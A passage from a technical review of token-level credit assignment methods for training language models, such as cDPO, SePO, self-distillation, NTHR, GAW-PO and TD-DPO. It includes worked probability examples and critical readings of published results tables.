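Better credit assignment is only one possible reason for the gain. When two responses share an opening, its tokens cancel in ordinary DPO, but cDPO gives each of them a weight of 1 in the chosen response and 1 − s in the rejected one, which leaves a net reward of s. cDPO therefore includes some likelihood training on shared openings, and RPO, which adds such training explicitly, came closest to it. This would also help to explain why chosen responses became more likely during cDPO training but less likely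 during DPO. Lin and colleagues also doubled the learning rate for cDPO because its weights shrink the penalty, but this doubled the push towards the chosen response too, whose weights had not shrunk.

They estimate that on GSM8K the two-model score needs only 0.002% of the computation of sampling continuations. The estimate counts a pass over a whole solution as generating a single token and leaves out the 64 solutions sampled per problem. The method still needs much less computation than sampling continuations, but more than 0.002% of it.

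Selective Preference Optimization, or SePO, gets its contrast from DPO itself. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, train a small model with DPO on part of the preference data and score every token in the full dataset by

score = log(probability after DPO / probability before DPO)

They then train a larger model on the lowest-scoring 30% of the tokens in each rejected response and the highest-scoring 30% in each chosen one. All remaining tokens have a weight of zero.

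The theory of DPO links the score to blame. If the only reward comes at the end of the response and DPO has found the ideal model, the score is proportional to the change in V at that token (with V adjusted for the penalty for moving away from the original model). A small model trained on part of the data is far from ideal. Its probabilities also change for any feature that tends to separate chosen from rejected responses, including style. If the end-of-sequence token lost as much probability as it did in Liu and colleagues' DPO run, SePO would probably rank it among the worst tokens in many rejected responses.

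The fixed share also causes errors. In a 200-token response, SePO penalizes 60 tokens whether one word is wrong or the whole response is nonsense.

According to Yang and colleagues, SePO improved five models on three benchmarks and beat the methods they compared it with. The scoring model could be much weaker than the model being trained, which had up to 16.8 times as many parameters. This is the most useful result for someone training a model with limited computing power, since scoring a large dataset with a small model takes little computation.

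The cDPO and SePO scores are now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 experiments below use GRPO and self-distillation as their main baselines, so we can't tell from them how cDPO or SePO would compare with newer methods.

### The gradient of a reward model

For open-ended requests, a trainer often has a reward model, a separate network that scores whole responses. Its gradient can show which change at a given position would raise the score. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine this gradient with how the penalty would change the token probabilities.

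Let C(b) be the predicted advantage of putting token b at a position, compared with the average over the model's own choices there. The reward model's gradient gives this number for every token in the vocabulary at once. If the model wrote token a, its credit is

d = [p(a) C(a) − Σ p(b)² C(b)] / σ

where σ is the standard deviation GRPO uses to normalize rewards. To first order, d is the change in the predicted reward from a small push that makes the written token more likely. In a response with negative advantage, training pushes the other way, so the tokens with the lowest d should get the largest penalties.

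Suppose a model is naming the capital of Australia, with the probabilities from the earlier four-city example. The reward model predicts a score one standard deviation higher for "Canberra" than for any other city.

| Token the model wrote | p | d | Predicted gain from penalizing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0.40 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Perth | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
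| Canberra | 0.20 | +0.18 | −0.18 |

Penalizing "Perth" brings no gain, even though it is as wrong as "Sydney". The penalty would raise the logits of "Melbourne" and "Sydney" more than that of "Canberra", and in this example the effects cancel exactly. Unlike the other weights in this section, d accounts for where the lost probability goes.

The weights come from a softmax over the positions of the response:

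w = T × softmax(A d / τ)

where T is the number of tokens, A the advantage, and τ a temperature that limits how unequal the weights can become. They average 1. In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues standardize the credits within each response and keep every weight between 0.25 and 4.

Gradient-based weights are a valid measure of blame only if replacing a token changes the reward model's score roughly as the gradient predicts. This is a strong assumption, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and replacing a token is a large one. The reward model must also use the same tokenizer as the model being trained.

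The largest gains came from Qwen3-14B-Base after light fine-tuning. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with direction-aware weights | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| The same weights in random positions | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| Sizes of the gradients only, without direction | 1.5 | 1.2 |

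The third row is a control that most studies of token weights lack. Shuffling keeps the weights as unequal as before but assigns them to the wrong tokens, and it performed worse than uniform GRPO. So the gain depends on which tokens get the large weights, as expected if the weights measure something real. The last row shows that training can go badly when a method finds influential positions without accounting for whether a penalty there would help.

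On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, the gains were 0.9 and 1.3 points, less than one standard deviation over three runs. The weights also apply to good responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better penalties.

In one example, a user asks which search engine fits the initials P, D and A, and the model names Google without enough evidence. "Google" gets a large share of the penalty. But a reward model's score also reflects tone, format and choice of words. The gradient can't separate false words from words that lower the score only because of style, so both can be penalized.

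### The same model with the answer in view

If a model has written a wrong solution and the trainer knows the right answer, the trainer can put that answer in the prompt and have the same model recompute the probability of each token in the solution, without generating new text. Let p be a token's original probability and q its probability with the answer in the prompt. If q is much lower than p, the token fits poorly with the right answer.

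Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, give a reason to treat this as blame. (The first authors of this paper and of SePO are two different people named Yang.) If the model uses the hint as Bayes' rule prescribes, then

q / p = Bₜ / Bₜ₋₁

where Bₜ is the probability, judged from the first t tokens, that the response will fit the answer in the prompt. When that answer is correct and the model's judgment is accurate, B is essentially the V of the earlier section. The ratio then measures the proportional change in V.

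In the earlier example, where the model has to halve 14 and add 5, the model wrote "8", which had a probability of 0.40, and V fell from 0.58 to 0.10. The rule gives "8" a q of 0.40 × 0.10/0.58, or about 0.07. If the only alternative was "7", with a probability of 0.60 and a V of 0.90 after it, the q for "7" is 0.93.

A proportional measure avoids the limit of 1 − p on how far a token can lower V. When the model is confident in "Sydney", V may fall only from 0.05 to 0.001, but that is still a factor of 50. When the model is shown the answer, it can identify a mistake that it was sure of before.

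For a response with a negative advantage, the weight is

w = (1 − λ) + λ × clip(p / q)

where clip limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Yang and colleagues show the model only the final answer and set ε to 0.2. They start λ at 0.5 and reduce it to zero over the first 50 training steps. For good responses they use q/p instead, so the tokens that fit the answer get the most credit.

*Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses the same weight with two changes. The model receives a full solution written by a stronger model, and the weights apply only to failed responses. The next table applies the formula to "8" and "7" with λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. The "7" comes from a different wrong response, "Half is 7 so 13", where it is a correct step. Both responses have an advantage of −0.58.

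| Token | p | q | p/q | After clipping | Weight | Token's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, disfavored | 0.40 | 0.07 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.64 |
| 7, favored | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.52 |

Clipping p/q keeps the weight between 1 − λε and 1 + λε, here 0.9 and 1.1. The weight is therefore always positive, so multiplying a negative advantage by it leaves the advantage negative. Only the check on the final answer determines whether training penalizes the response, and the hint affects only how much it penalizes each token. The drawback is that the correct "7" still gets 90% of the uniform penalty.

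The results of Self-Distilled RLVR are surprising because its method barely departs from GRPO. Every weight stayed between 0.9 and 1.1, and after 50 of the 200 training steps the method was identical to GRPO. (This description follows the paper's algorithm, but another of its formulas would leave the largest penalties unclipped.) Yet when Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, it averaged 56.2 on five benchmarks, compared with 53.9 for GRPO and 51.5 before training. They report no variation between runs, so the gain may be partly luck. Like Hu and colleagues, they also weighted tokens in good responses.

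Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence on penalties. They trained Qwen3-4B with solutions by Qwen3-32B and tested it on three mathematics competitions.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2 |
| GRPO | 60.6 |
| Weights on failures, final answer in view | 61.7 |
| Weights on failures, three-sentence hint in view | 61.7 |
| Weights on failures, outline of up to eight steps in view | 62.5 |
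| Weights on failures, full solution in view | 63.9 |
| Weights on failures and successes, full solution in view | 61.4 |

The full solution scored 3.3 points higher than GRPO by weighting only the penalties, and extending the weights to successful responses removed most of that gain. But the competitions have 30 problems each, with four attempts per problem, so 3.3 points is about 12 correct answers out of 360. Chen and colleagues improved every student by 1.2 to 4.7 points over its starting score across twelve student-teacher pairs, though the largest student had only 4 billion parameters.

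Chen and colleagues also found that the hint changed probabilities most where the model was already uncertain. The rank correlation between the size of the change and the entropy was between 0.83 and 0.90. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a token whose probability stays near 0.99 can't show much change. But the correlation means a simpler weight based on entropy might have much the same effect, and the ablation doesn't include one. They say their analysis doesn't establish which tokens the weights help, or why.

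This signal can penalize tokens just because they are unnecessary once the answer is known. "Let me check" or an attempt at a second method may become less probable when the model is given the answer, even if those tokens are useful without it. Giving the model a full solution also makes it favor that solution's method, so the first token of another valid method may be scored as a mistake.

### Weights without a direction

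Some tasks have several checks, and a response can pass one and fail another. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, compute separate weights for each check. One of their tasks is to write an SQL database query, with separate rewards for using the right format, running successfully, and returning the right result.

For each reward, the model scores its own response twice, once with all the information the checks use and once without the information for that reward. The weight depends on how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are:

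w = (1 − β) + β × (distance at this token / average distance in the response)

where β is the share of the advantage that the method redistributes. When a query asks for a table called "telefone" that doesn't exist, the database's error message changes the model's predictions most at "telefone", and the penalty for a failed query falls mainly there. Correct formatting tags keep the credit they earned from the format check.

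The distance has no sign, so it can be as large at a token that the information confirms as it is at one that the information contradicts. The signal finds the part of the response that a check depends on, which isn't always the part that is wrong. For example, a correctly chosen column might take a large share of the penalty for a wrong column elsewhere.

Even so, the method raised average accuracy on six test sets from 67.3% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with a baseline that used the same separate rewards but weighted all tokens equally. Each token keeps at least 1 − β of its uniform weight, which limits the damage when the distance assigns extra weight to the wrong tokens. Hu and colleagues' version without direction, which collapsed, let the weights become far more concentrated.

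### When the teacher can reverse a penalty

A model that can see the answer can also act as a teacher, rather than only scale a penalty. In this approach, called self-distillation, training moves the student's probability for each token from p towards the teacher's probability, q. This is the natural way to protect a correct intermediate step in a wrong response, because the teacher can raise the step's probability while the outcome reward lowers it.

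Jiang and colleagues study training that combines the reward and teacher signals. In the arithmetic example, where the advantage is −0.58, the reward pushes the logit of each of the two tokens by −0.58 × (1 − p), and the teacher pushes it by q − p.

| Token | Reward | Teacher | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, the mistake | −0.35 | −0.33 | −0.68 |
| 7, the correct step | −0.23 | +0.33 | +0.10 |

When the reward and teacher signals are equally strong, the teacher's signal protects the correct step from the penalty and nearly doubles the penalty on the mistake. But Jiang and colleagues measured reward gradients up to 13,000 times as large as the teacher's, and at that ratio the correct step would get almost no protection. The two signals pushed in opposite directions at about 40% of tokens. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K with simple combinations of the two, training collapsed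 within 500 steps.

One of their remedies rescales the two signals and drops the teacher's wherever it opposes the reward's. This kept training stable, but at the correct "7" it would remove the teacher's signal and leave the penalty, when assigning blame fairly would require the opposite.

Yang and colleagues found that a model trained only to follow the teacher began to appeal to a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt, and its accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps. The teacher's probabilities depend on an answer the student can't see, so the student can match them only on average, and any remaining pressure to match them teaches it to associate particular questions with particular answers. In Chen and colleagues' test, accuracy fell from 63.3 at step 25 to 55.8 at step 150, while responses shrank from about 16,800 tokens to 12,500. This fits the idea that a teacher that knows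 the answer discourages exploration.

The clearest negative result outside short problems comes from *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026). They train an agent to repair code that fails to compile, in runs that average around 20 steps of reading, editing and testing. Two forms of self-distillation, in which the teacher had extra information in its prompt, did worse than their GRPO baseline. One made the agent finish too early, and the other made its output less varied and its tool use worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since most tokens in a long run don't affect the outcome but still contribute to the distance between student and teacher.

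Other comparisons are mixed:

| Study and task | Model size | GRPO | Self-distillation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, questions about images | 8B | 53.9 | 52.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, mathematics | 4B | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Zhai and colleagues, database queries | 3B | 65.4 | 59.0 |
| Zhai and colleagues, database queries | 7B | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 1.7B | 35.7 | 39.7 |
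| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 8B | 61.2 | 61.7 |

Self-distillation did best in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which used each method's highest score during training. Using the highest score would hide a later decline like the ones Yang's and Chen's groups observed.

In self-distillation the teacher sets the direction of the update as well as its size, so these results are not direct evidence against weights that only scale a penalty. The code-repair study suggests that token-level signals may carry too little information in long runs, and a coarser signal worked there. A stronger model, Kimi-K2.5, compares each finished repair with the developer's repair, and a strong model also scores every step from 0 to 1 for correctness and new information. In a run with a positive advantage, a step's weight is its score divided by the average score. In a run with a negative advantage, the weight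 is 2 minus that ratio, with a minimum of 0.1, and the weights are then rescaled to keep the total unchanged. For example, if such a run has two steps of equal length that score 0.9 and 0.3, their penalty weights are 0.5 and 1.5.

Adding these weights to GRPO raised the share of correct repairs from 0.48 to 0.53 and cut the average run from 23.5 steps to 17.0. The scores apply only to runs whose code compiles in the end, so a run that never compiles still gets the same penalty on every token the agent wrote.

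## Sparing tokens that good responses also need

The methods in the previous section all estimate how much a token is to blame for a bad response. A trainer can instead estimate how much penalizing the token would hurt good responses, and reduce the penalty where the harm would be large. This approach uses the fourth definition of a bad token given earlier. The trainer needs some good responses for comparison, but doesn't need to know where the error is.

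### Correct responses that barely gain

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured the harm directly. They took three models of 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, sampled eight responses to each mathematics question, and kept only the questions with both right and wrong responses. For each question, they started again from the original model, made a single GRPO update, and recorded the average change in the log-likelihood of the right responses.

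An update that rewards correct responses should make them clearly more likely, but for many questions the gain was tiny. For DeepSeek-1.5B on AIME problems, the correct responses to a large share of the questions became less likely. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement, which they define as a change in log-likelihood below some small threshold ε.

To test whether the penalties were responsible, they repeated the updates with every negative advantage set to zero. The right responses then gained much more, often several times as much on the questions where GRPO had helped least. But for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, some right responses gained less without the penalties. A penalty on a wrong response can move probability towards a right one, as a penalty on "Sydney" does for "Canberra".

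The wrong responses to the worst-affected questions were often nearly right. In one, the model had to find the numbers of crossing points, a and b, for two pairs of curves and give 10a + b. It correctly found a = 2 but got b = 0 instead of 1, so it answered 20 instead of 21. Another response reached the correct answer, 8, but didn't put it in the required format. In a third, about a lock with ten buttons, the model reached the correct answer, 770, more than once but kept checking until it ran out of space. A uniform penalty on either of the last two responses also penalizes the tokens that give the correct answer.

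### A score for the harm

Deng and colleagues calculate the harm token by token from two vectors. The first is the hidden state h, the model's internal summary of the prefix, which the final layer turns into logits. The second is the prediction error e, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. For the token the model wrote, the entry is 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. For every other token, the entry is minus its own probability.

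For a token u in a wrong response, the score is a sum over every token v in the right responses to the same question:

score(u) = Σ (e_u · e_v) × (h_u · h_v)

The formula follows from the final layer, which multiplies h by a matrix W to get the logits. The gradient of log p with respect to W is therefore the outer product of e and h, and the inner product of two such gradients is (e_u · e_v)(h_u · h_v). The score is thus the inner product that gradient entanglement depends on, calculated for one penalized token and for the final layer only. A small penalty on u changes the total log-likelihood of the right responses by minus the score times the step size.

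In the earlier four-city example, the model gives "Melbourne" 0.40, "Sydney" 0.30, "Canberra" 0.20 and "Perth" 0.10. Suppose a correct response says "Canberra", and the hidden states in both responses are the same vector of length 1.

| Token in the wrong response | Score against "Canberra" |
|---|---|
| Canberra | +0.90 |
| Perth | 0 |
| Sydney | −0.20 |
| Melbourne | −0.30 |

A wrong response might correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital and make its mistake later. Penalizing "Canberra" would then make the right response much less likely, while penalizing "Sydney" or "Melbourne" would make it more likely.

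The method, Negative Token Hidden Reward (NTHR), spares a token in a wrong response if its score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, Deng and colleagues score the tokens of each correct response against all the correct responses, average the scores within each response, and take the lowest average. A token is therefore spared if supporting it would help the correct responses more than supporting an average token from the lowest-scoring correct response.

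The penalty on a qualifying token is its usual advantage times a factor η. In the single-update test η was 0. In the longer training runs it was

η = 2 |r − 0.5|

where r is the share of right responses in the group. With four right responses out of eight, the qualifying tokens get no penalty. With two or six they get half, and with one or seven, three quarters.

One question is how many elements the set of primes below 30 shares with the set of positive odd numbers. The answer is 9. The wrong response lists the ten primes correctly, then lists the odd numbers only up to 27, leaves 29 out of the intersection, and counts 8. Words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" get high scores, but a correct solution also needs them.

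The calculation reuses hidden states that GRPO computes anyway, and took about 4% of the training time. It can also make training reward wording that the whole group shares, even though that wording made no difference to the outcome. With one right response out of four, an opening common to all four has a total advantage of zero under GRPO. If the opening's score is above the threshold in the three wrong responses, η is 0.5, which halves the penalty, and the total becomes 1.73 − 0.87, or about +0.87.

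### Likelihood gains and test scores

In the single-update test, exempting the high-scoring tokens consistently raised the likelihood of the right responses by a large margin for all three models. Exempting the same number of randomly chosen tokens raised it only modestly, which confirms that the scores identify the penalties that make right responses less likely. This result wasn't guaranteed, because the formula covers only the final layer and the update changes the whole model. Deng and colleagues ran this control only for likelihood, not for accuracy.

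Dropping all penalties raised the likelihood of correct responses far more than GRPO did on many questions, but it led to worse test results. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training on MATH, with one attempt at each test problem.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Right responses only | NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| AMC | 20.0 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
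| MATH500 | 39.6 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Minerva | 7.7 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| Olympiad | 24.9 | 34.1 | 31.0 | 34.2 |
| Average | 19.10 | 41.14 | 39.84 | 41.94 |

NTHR beat GRPO by 0.80 points on average, but 0.68 of those points come from solving one more AIME problem. AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score from 13.3 to 16.7. One AIME problem also accounts for about half of the gap between GRPO and training on correct responses alone.

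The average score was higher with NTHR in all six comparisons that Deng and colleagues ran, and the six together are better evidence than any one alone. But the average weights a 30-problem test the same as MATH500, which has 500 problems. On MATH500 alone, the score was higher with NTHR in three comparisons and lower in the other three.

| Model | GRPO average | NTHR average | Change on MATH500 |
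|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.72 | 12.66 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.96 | 28.48 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.14 | 41.94 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 37.80 | 39.60 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 49.1 | 50.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.88 | 36.30 | −1.0 |

Changing η also mattered about as much as choosing between NTHR and GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, setting η to 1 − r gave 42.66 and setting it to r gave 40.60, which is below GRPO. On Qwen2.5-3B the order reversed, with 34.68 for 1 − r and 36.54 for r. Nothing in the theory predicts this reversal, so chance is a likely explanation.

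The most useful ablation applied η to every token in the wrong responses, which weakens the penalty without selecting tokens. The average fell by 1.94 points to 40.00. This result favours selection, but one AIME problem and three AMC problems account for the entire gap.

These experiments provide good evidence that uniform penalties suppress correct responses, and that an easily computed score can identify the tokens involved. The evidence that sparing those tokens improves a model's answers is much weaker.

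### Comparing gradients in DPO

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to DPO with a fuller measure of the gradients. For each token in a rejected response, it compares the gradient of the token's log-probability with the gradient for the chosen response in the same pair and with the average gradient over all chosen responses in the dataset. The token's score is the larger of the two inner products, so it counts as needed if either one is large.

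Full gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model for every token would take too much computation. Dutulescu and colleagues instead measure gradients on a small untrained adapter, a set of about 160 million extra parameters that covers the main directions of each weight matrix. Scoring about 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run, but the scores can be reused in every later run on those pairs.

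The weight on a rejected token is

w = σ(−score / largest absolute score in the response)

where σ is the logistic function. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the most needed token keeps about a quarter of its penalty, and even the most harmful one loses about a quarter. Tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1.

A gradient depends on the prefix, so it can distinguish uses of the same token that a simple list of shared words would treat alike. When a user asked for a JSON array and nothing else, and the rejected response put the array inside a code block, the marker that opens the block got a large weight. The same marker got a small weight in a response to a prompt without that instruction. In a chemistry answer, "acid" got a small weight where it was correct and a large one where it was wrong.

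Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 with each method and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks over three runs. GAW-PO scored 41.99, DPO 41.02, and the best of six other methods 41.34. The comparison with DPO is confounded because GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's. When both used the higher rate, they performed similarly at the usual values of β.

The larger effect appeared at small values of β, which constrain the model less. DPO did best at around 0.02 and had lost almost all its ability by 0.002, where GAW-PO did best. Two controls at β = 0.002 help explain why. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights. The other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1.

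| Weights on rejected tokens | All 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) | The other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.82 | 75.35 | 45.07 |
| Uniform | 45.73 | 62.40 | 44.07 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 43.51 |

Halving the penalty on every token was thus enough to prevent the collapse. Choosing the tokens added 2.09 points, but more than half of that came from HumanEval+, and the gain on the other ten benchmarks averaged about 1 point. HumanEval+ seems to be unusually sensitive. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced GAW-PO's average of all chosen responses with two averages, one for each of two clusters, the HumanEval+ score fell to 63.01. With four clusters, it was back at 75.63. A habit such as how the model lays out code could produce swings like these without much change in programming ability.

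This is still the best controlled evidence for sparing needed tokens. The uniform and random controls have almost the same average weight as the method, and they were evaluated on accuracy, unlike Deng and colleagues' random control. But the evidence comes from one model and one dataset, at a value of β that few trainers would use with ordinary DPO.

### Removing frequent tokens from both responses

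Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, use a mask that needs no gradients. They count tokens in 4,000 training pairs and mask every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the text. About 50 types exceed this threshold, including "the", "and", the comma and the line break. The mask removes these tokens from the DPO score of both the chosen and the rejected response, but they remain in the prefix when the model predicts later tokens.

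The argument for the mask is that frequent tokens carry little information about which response is better. With three common tokenizers, the masked token types made up 36% to 41% of response text but 47% to 52% of the text the two responses shared. Saini and colleagues also tested a reward model on edited responses. It agreed with human judgments 67.8% of the time on complete responses, 61.4% without the frequent tokens, and 51.7%, close to chance, with only the frequent tokens. Deleting the same number of random tokens lowered agreement to 56.67%.

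In the pair that ends in "Canberra." or "Sydney.", the shared opening already cancels out in DPO, but the full stop does not. Masking the full stop in both responses leaves only the two cities in the comparison.

Saini and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B scored 50.43% on AlpacaEval 2 with DPO and 53.06% with the mask, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.72% with DPO and 52.78% with the mask. But the gain on Llama depended on the size of the mask.

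| Token types masked | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.43% |
| About 25 | 48.15% |
| About 50 | 53.06% |
| About 100 | 42.70% |

Masking the 25 most frequent types hurt, though it should have helped a little if frequent tokens only add noise. Masking 50 types also helped on Qwen, which makes pure luck less likely, but the theory doesn't explain why masking 50 types would help when masking 25 hurts.

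Masks of 50 random, rare or moderately frequent types scored between 49.55% and 50.18%, about the same as DPO. These controls are weaker than they look because most token types rarely occur. In Saini and colleagues' counts for Qwen's tokenizer, a random selection needed about 21,000 types to cover as much text as the 52 most frequent ones. Fifty random types would cover about 0.1% of the text, so that control was almost the same as ordinary DPO. A better control would mask the same number of tokens as the real mask, but at random positions.

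### Evidence against removing shared tokens

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai et al., 2026) reports that removing shared tokens altogether worked badly. It trains dialogue models for therapy with autistic children, where sycophancy is a common fault. If a child says that apples are blue, the model may agree or follow the child onto another subject, though a therapist should do neither.

Lai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite responses to add or remove sycophancy with as few changes as possible, so the two responses in each pair differ only in the passages that make one of them sycophantic. A program finds the passages the two responses share. In the rejected response, differing tokens get a weight of 2 and shared tokens 0.5. All tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 182 test dialogues, with GPT-4.1 judging sycophancy.

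| Training | Responses without sycophancy | Four-word repetition | Responses of 30 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 58.24% | 0.98% | 2.20% |
| DPO | 86.81% | 4.13% | 10.44% |
| TD-DPO | 92.31% | 0.33% | 0.55% |

TD-DPO's lead over DPO is ten dialogues. A human expert also preferred TD-DPO, by 92.86% to 87.91%, and TD-DPO beat DPO on two other models. Measured against a set of reference responses, both methods changed the differing tokens by about the same amount, but DPO changed the shared tokens more. DPO also made the model much less likely to stop where the reference response ended. The end-of-sequence token also lost the most probability in Liu and colleagues' DPO run, and in the TD-DPO comparison the repetition shows that the loss did harm.

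Lai and colleagues then varied the two weights. Lowering the weight on shared tokens reduced sycophancy up to a point, but sycophancy increased again when the weight came close to zero. They reached the same conclusion with a stricter mask that removed shared tokens from both responses. They suggest that shared tokens act as anchors that keep the model from drifting. When they dropped the instruction to make as few changes as possible when writing the pairs, TD-DPO's score fell from 92.31% to 87.91%, a larger drop than for any method they compared it with. Weights that depend on the differences between two responses work best when those differences are few and relevant.

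This seems to contradict the results with frequent tokens, where a weight of zero on both sides helped. The next table applies each method to the pair about Australia. The full stop is again at 0.95 after "Canberra" and 0.90 after "Sydney", with the same logits at both positions. The opening's net weight is its weight in the chosen response minus its weight in the rejected one.

| Method | Full stop, chosen | Full stop, rejected | Net push on the full stop | Net weight on the shared opening |
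|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Frequent-token mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TD-DPO | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| GAW-PO | 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | −0.02 to +0.02 | +0.27 to +0.73 |

All three alternatives remove most or all of DPO's downward push on the full stop, but they differ in their effect on the opening. Masking it in both responses changes nothing, because it would have cancelled anyway. Reducing its weight only in the rejected response leaves a net reward for the opening, so the model also gets some ordinary training on the text of good responses. That reward could be the anchor Lai and colleagues have in mind. It would also fit their finding that reweighting only the rejected response worked better than reweighting both or only the chosen one.

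The two findings also come from different comparisons. Saini and colleagues compared their mask with DPO, where every token has a weight of 1. Lai and colleagues used the strict mask to test whether shared tokens should keep some weight. A model could do better with a mask than with plain DPO, and better still with a reduced penalty. The masks also cover different text. A list of 50 frequent types leaves most content words unmasked, whereas a mask on everything shared can cover nearly all of a response that is only about 15 Chinese characters long.

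So the results don't conflict directly, and together they favour reducing the penalty on the rejected side over removing shared tokens from both sides. But part of the advantage of GAW-PO and TD-DPO may come from rewarding shared text, and adding likelihood training on the chosen response to ordinary DPO might give the same benefit.

### When the needed token is the bad one

All of these methods spare a token because good responses use it, but the same token can be the error in a bad response. In the earlier problem about a hunter, the model wrote "3 * 3" where it needed 3 times 12, so the second "3" was wrong. Saini and colleagues mask the digit 3 as a frequent type with each of the three tokenizers, so their mask would exempt the one token that needed a penalty.

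The token that ends a response is on the same lists. Masking it should protect it from the decline that DPO caused in the therapy model. But if a medical answer is bad because it stops before a necessary warning, stopping there is the error, and the mask removes any direct signal against it.

Scores that depend on the prefix sometimes do better. In the problem about primes, the wrong response closes the list of shared elements after 23, which leaves out 29. A right response has a comma after 23 and closes the list after 29. Suppose the model gives the comma a probability of 0.8 and the closing bracket 0.2 after 23, and gives the comma 0.1 and the bracket 0.9 after 29. The error products for the wrong response's bracket are then −0.32 with the right response's comma and +0.16 with the right response's bracket.

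The right response in Deng and colleagues' example also closes three other lists, and each adds at most 0.16 to the score, depending on how similar the hidden states are. If the model represents all these positions alike, the total score is +0.32, so penalizing the wrong bracket would harm the right response, and the method may spare the bracket. If the similarity to the three other lists is only a tenth as strong, the total is −0.11 and the bracket keeps its full penalty. The score can therefore identify this error only if the model already distinguishes a complete list from an incomplete one, which a small model that often makes the mistake may not do.

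In the examples that Deng's and Dutulescu's groups publish, the wrong words mostly keep their penalties. Neither group counts how often the method spares an error that a reader would have marked.

A positive score also isn't enough to decide whether to penalize a token, because it measures how much the penalty would harm good responses but not the benefit of making the error rarer. Penalizing the early end of a medical answer may be worthwhile even if it makes complete answers slightly less likely to stop on time. This is a reason to reduce penalties instead of removing them, as GAW-PO does by keeping weights at or above 0.27. When half of a group's responses are right, NTHR sets η to zero, which removes the penalty on the spared tokens entirely, including any errors among them.

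## Penalties that begin at the first wrong step

Whether a token such as "3" is wrong often depends on the statement around it, but a whole line of a solution is usually either true or false. Many methods for training on mathematical reasoning therefore divide a response into steps, often a line or a short paragraph each, and look for the wrong step. A solution also has far fewer steps than tokens, so a judge can check every step in one reading.

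These methods share a rule: training should not punish correct text for an error that comes after it. They differ in how they treat the text that follows the error. Suppose a model solves the earlier problem about the hunter, who kills 12 cougars and three times as many wolves, in three steps:

1. The hunter killed 12 cougars.
2. He killed 3 * 3 = 9 wolves.
3. Together that makes 12 + 9 = 21 animals.

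Step 2 is the first wrong step. Step 3 adds correctly but gives the wrong total. A trainer has three options for step 3:

- penalize it together with step 2, as part of the same failed attempt
- judge it separately, and spare it because the addition is right
- ignore it, as Training with Annotations ignores the text after an error in a translation

In 2024, before the methods below appeared, Setlur and colleagues applied step-level credit to incorrect synthetic solutions, which are wrong answers a model has written as training material.

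### Rewarding the opening and penalizing the rest

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, penalize everything from the first wrong step onwards. (This Liu is not the first author of the DPO study that tracked the end-of-sequence token.) Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), works as follows:

1. The model numbers its steps as it writes: "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on.
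2. If the final answer is wrong, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters scores each step. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error.
3. Every token in a right response gets a value of 1. In a wrong response, tokens in the correct opening get a value of α, normally 0.5, and all other tokens get 0.
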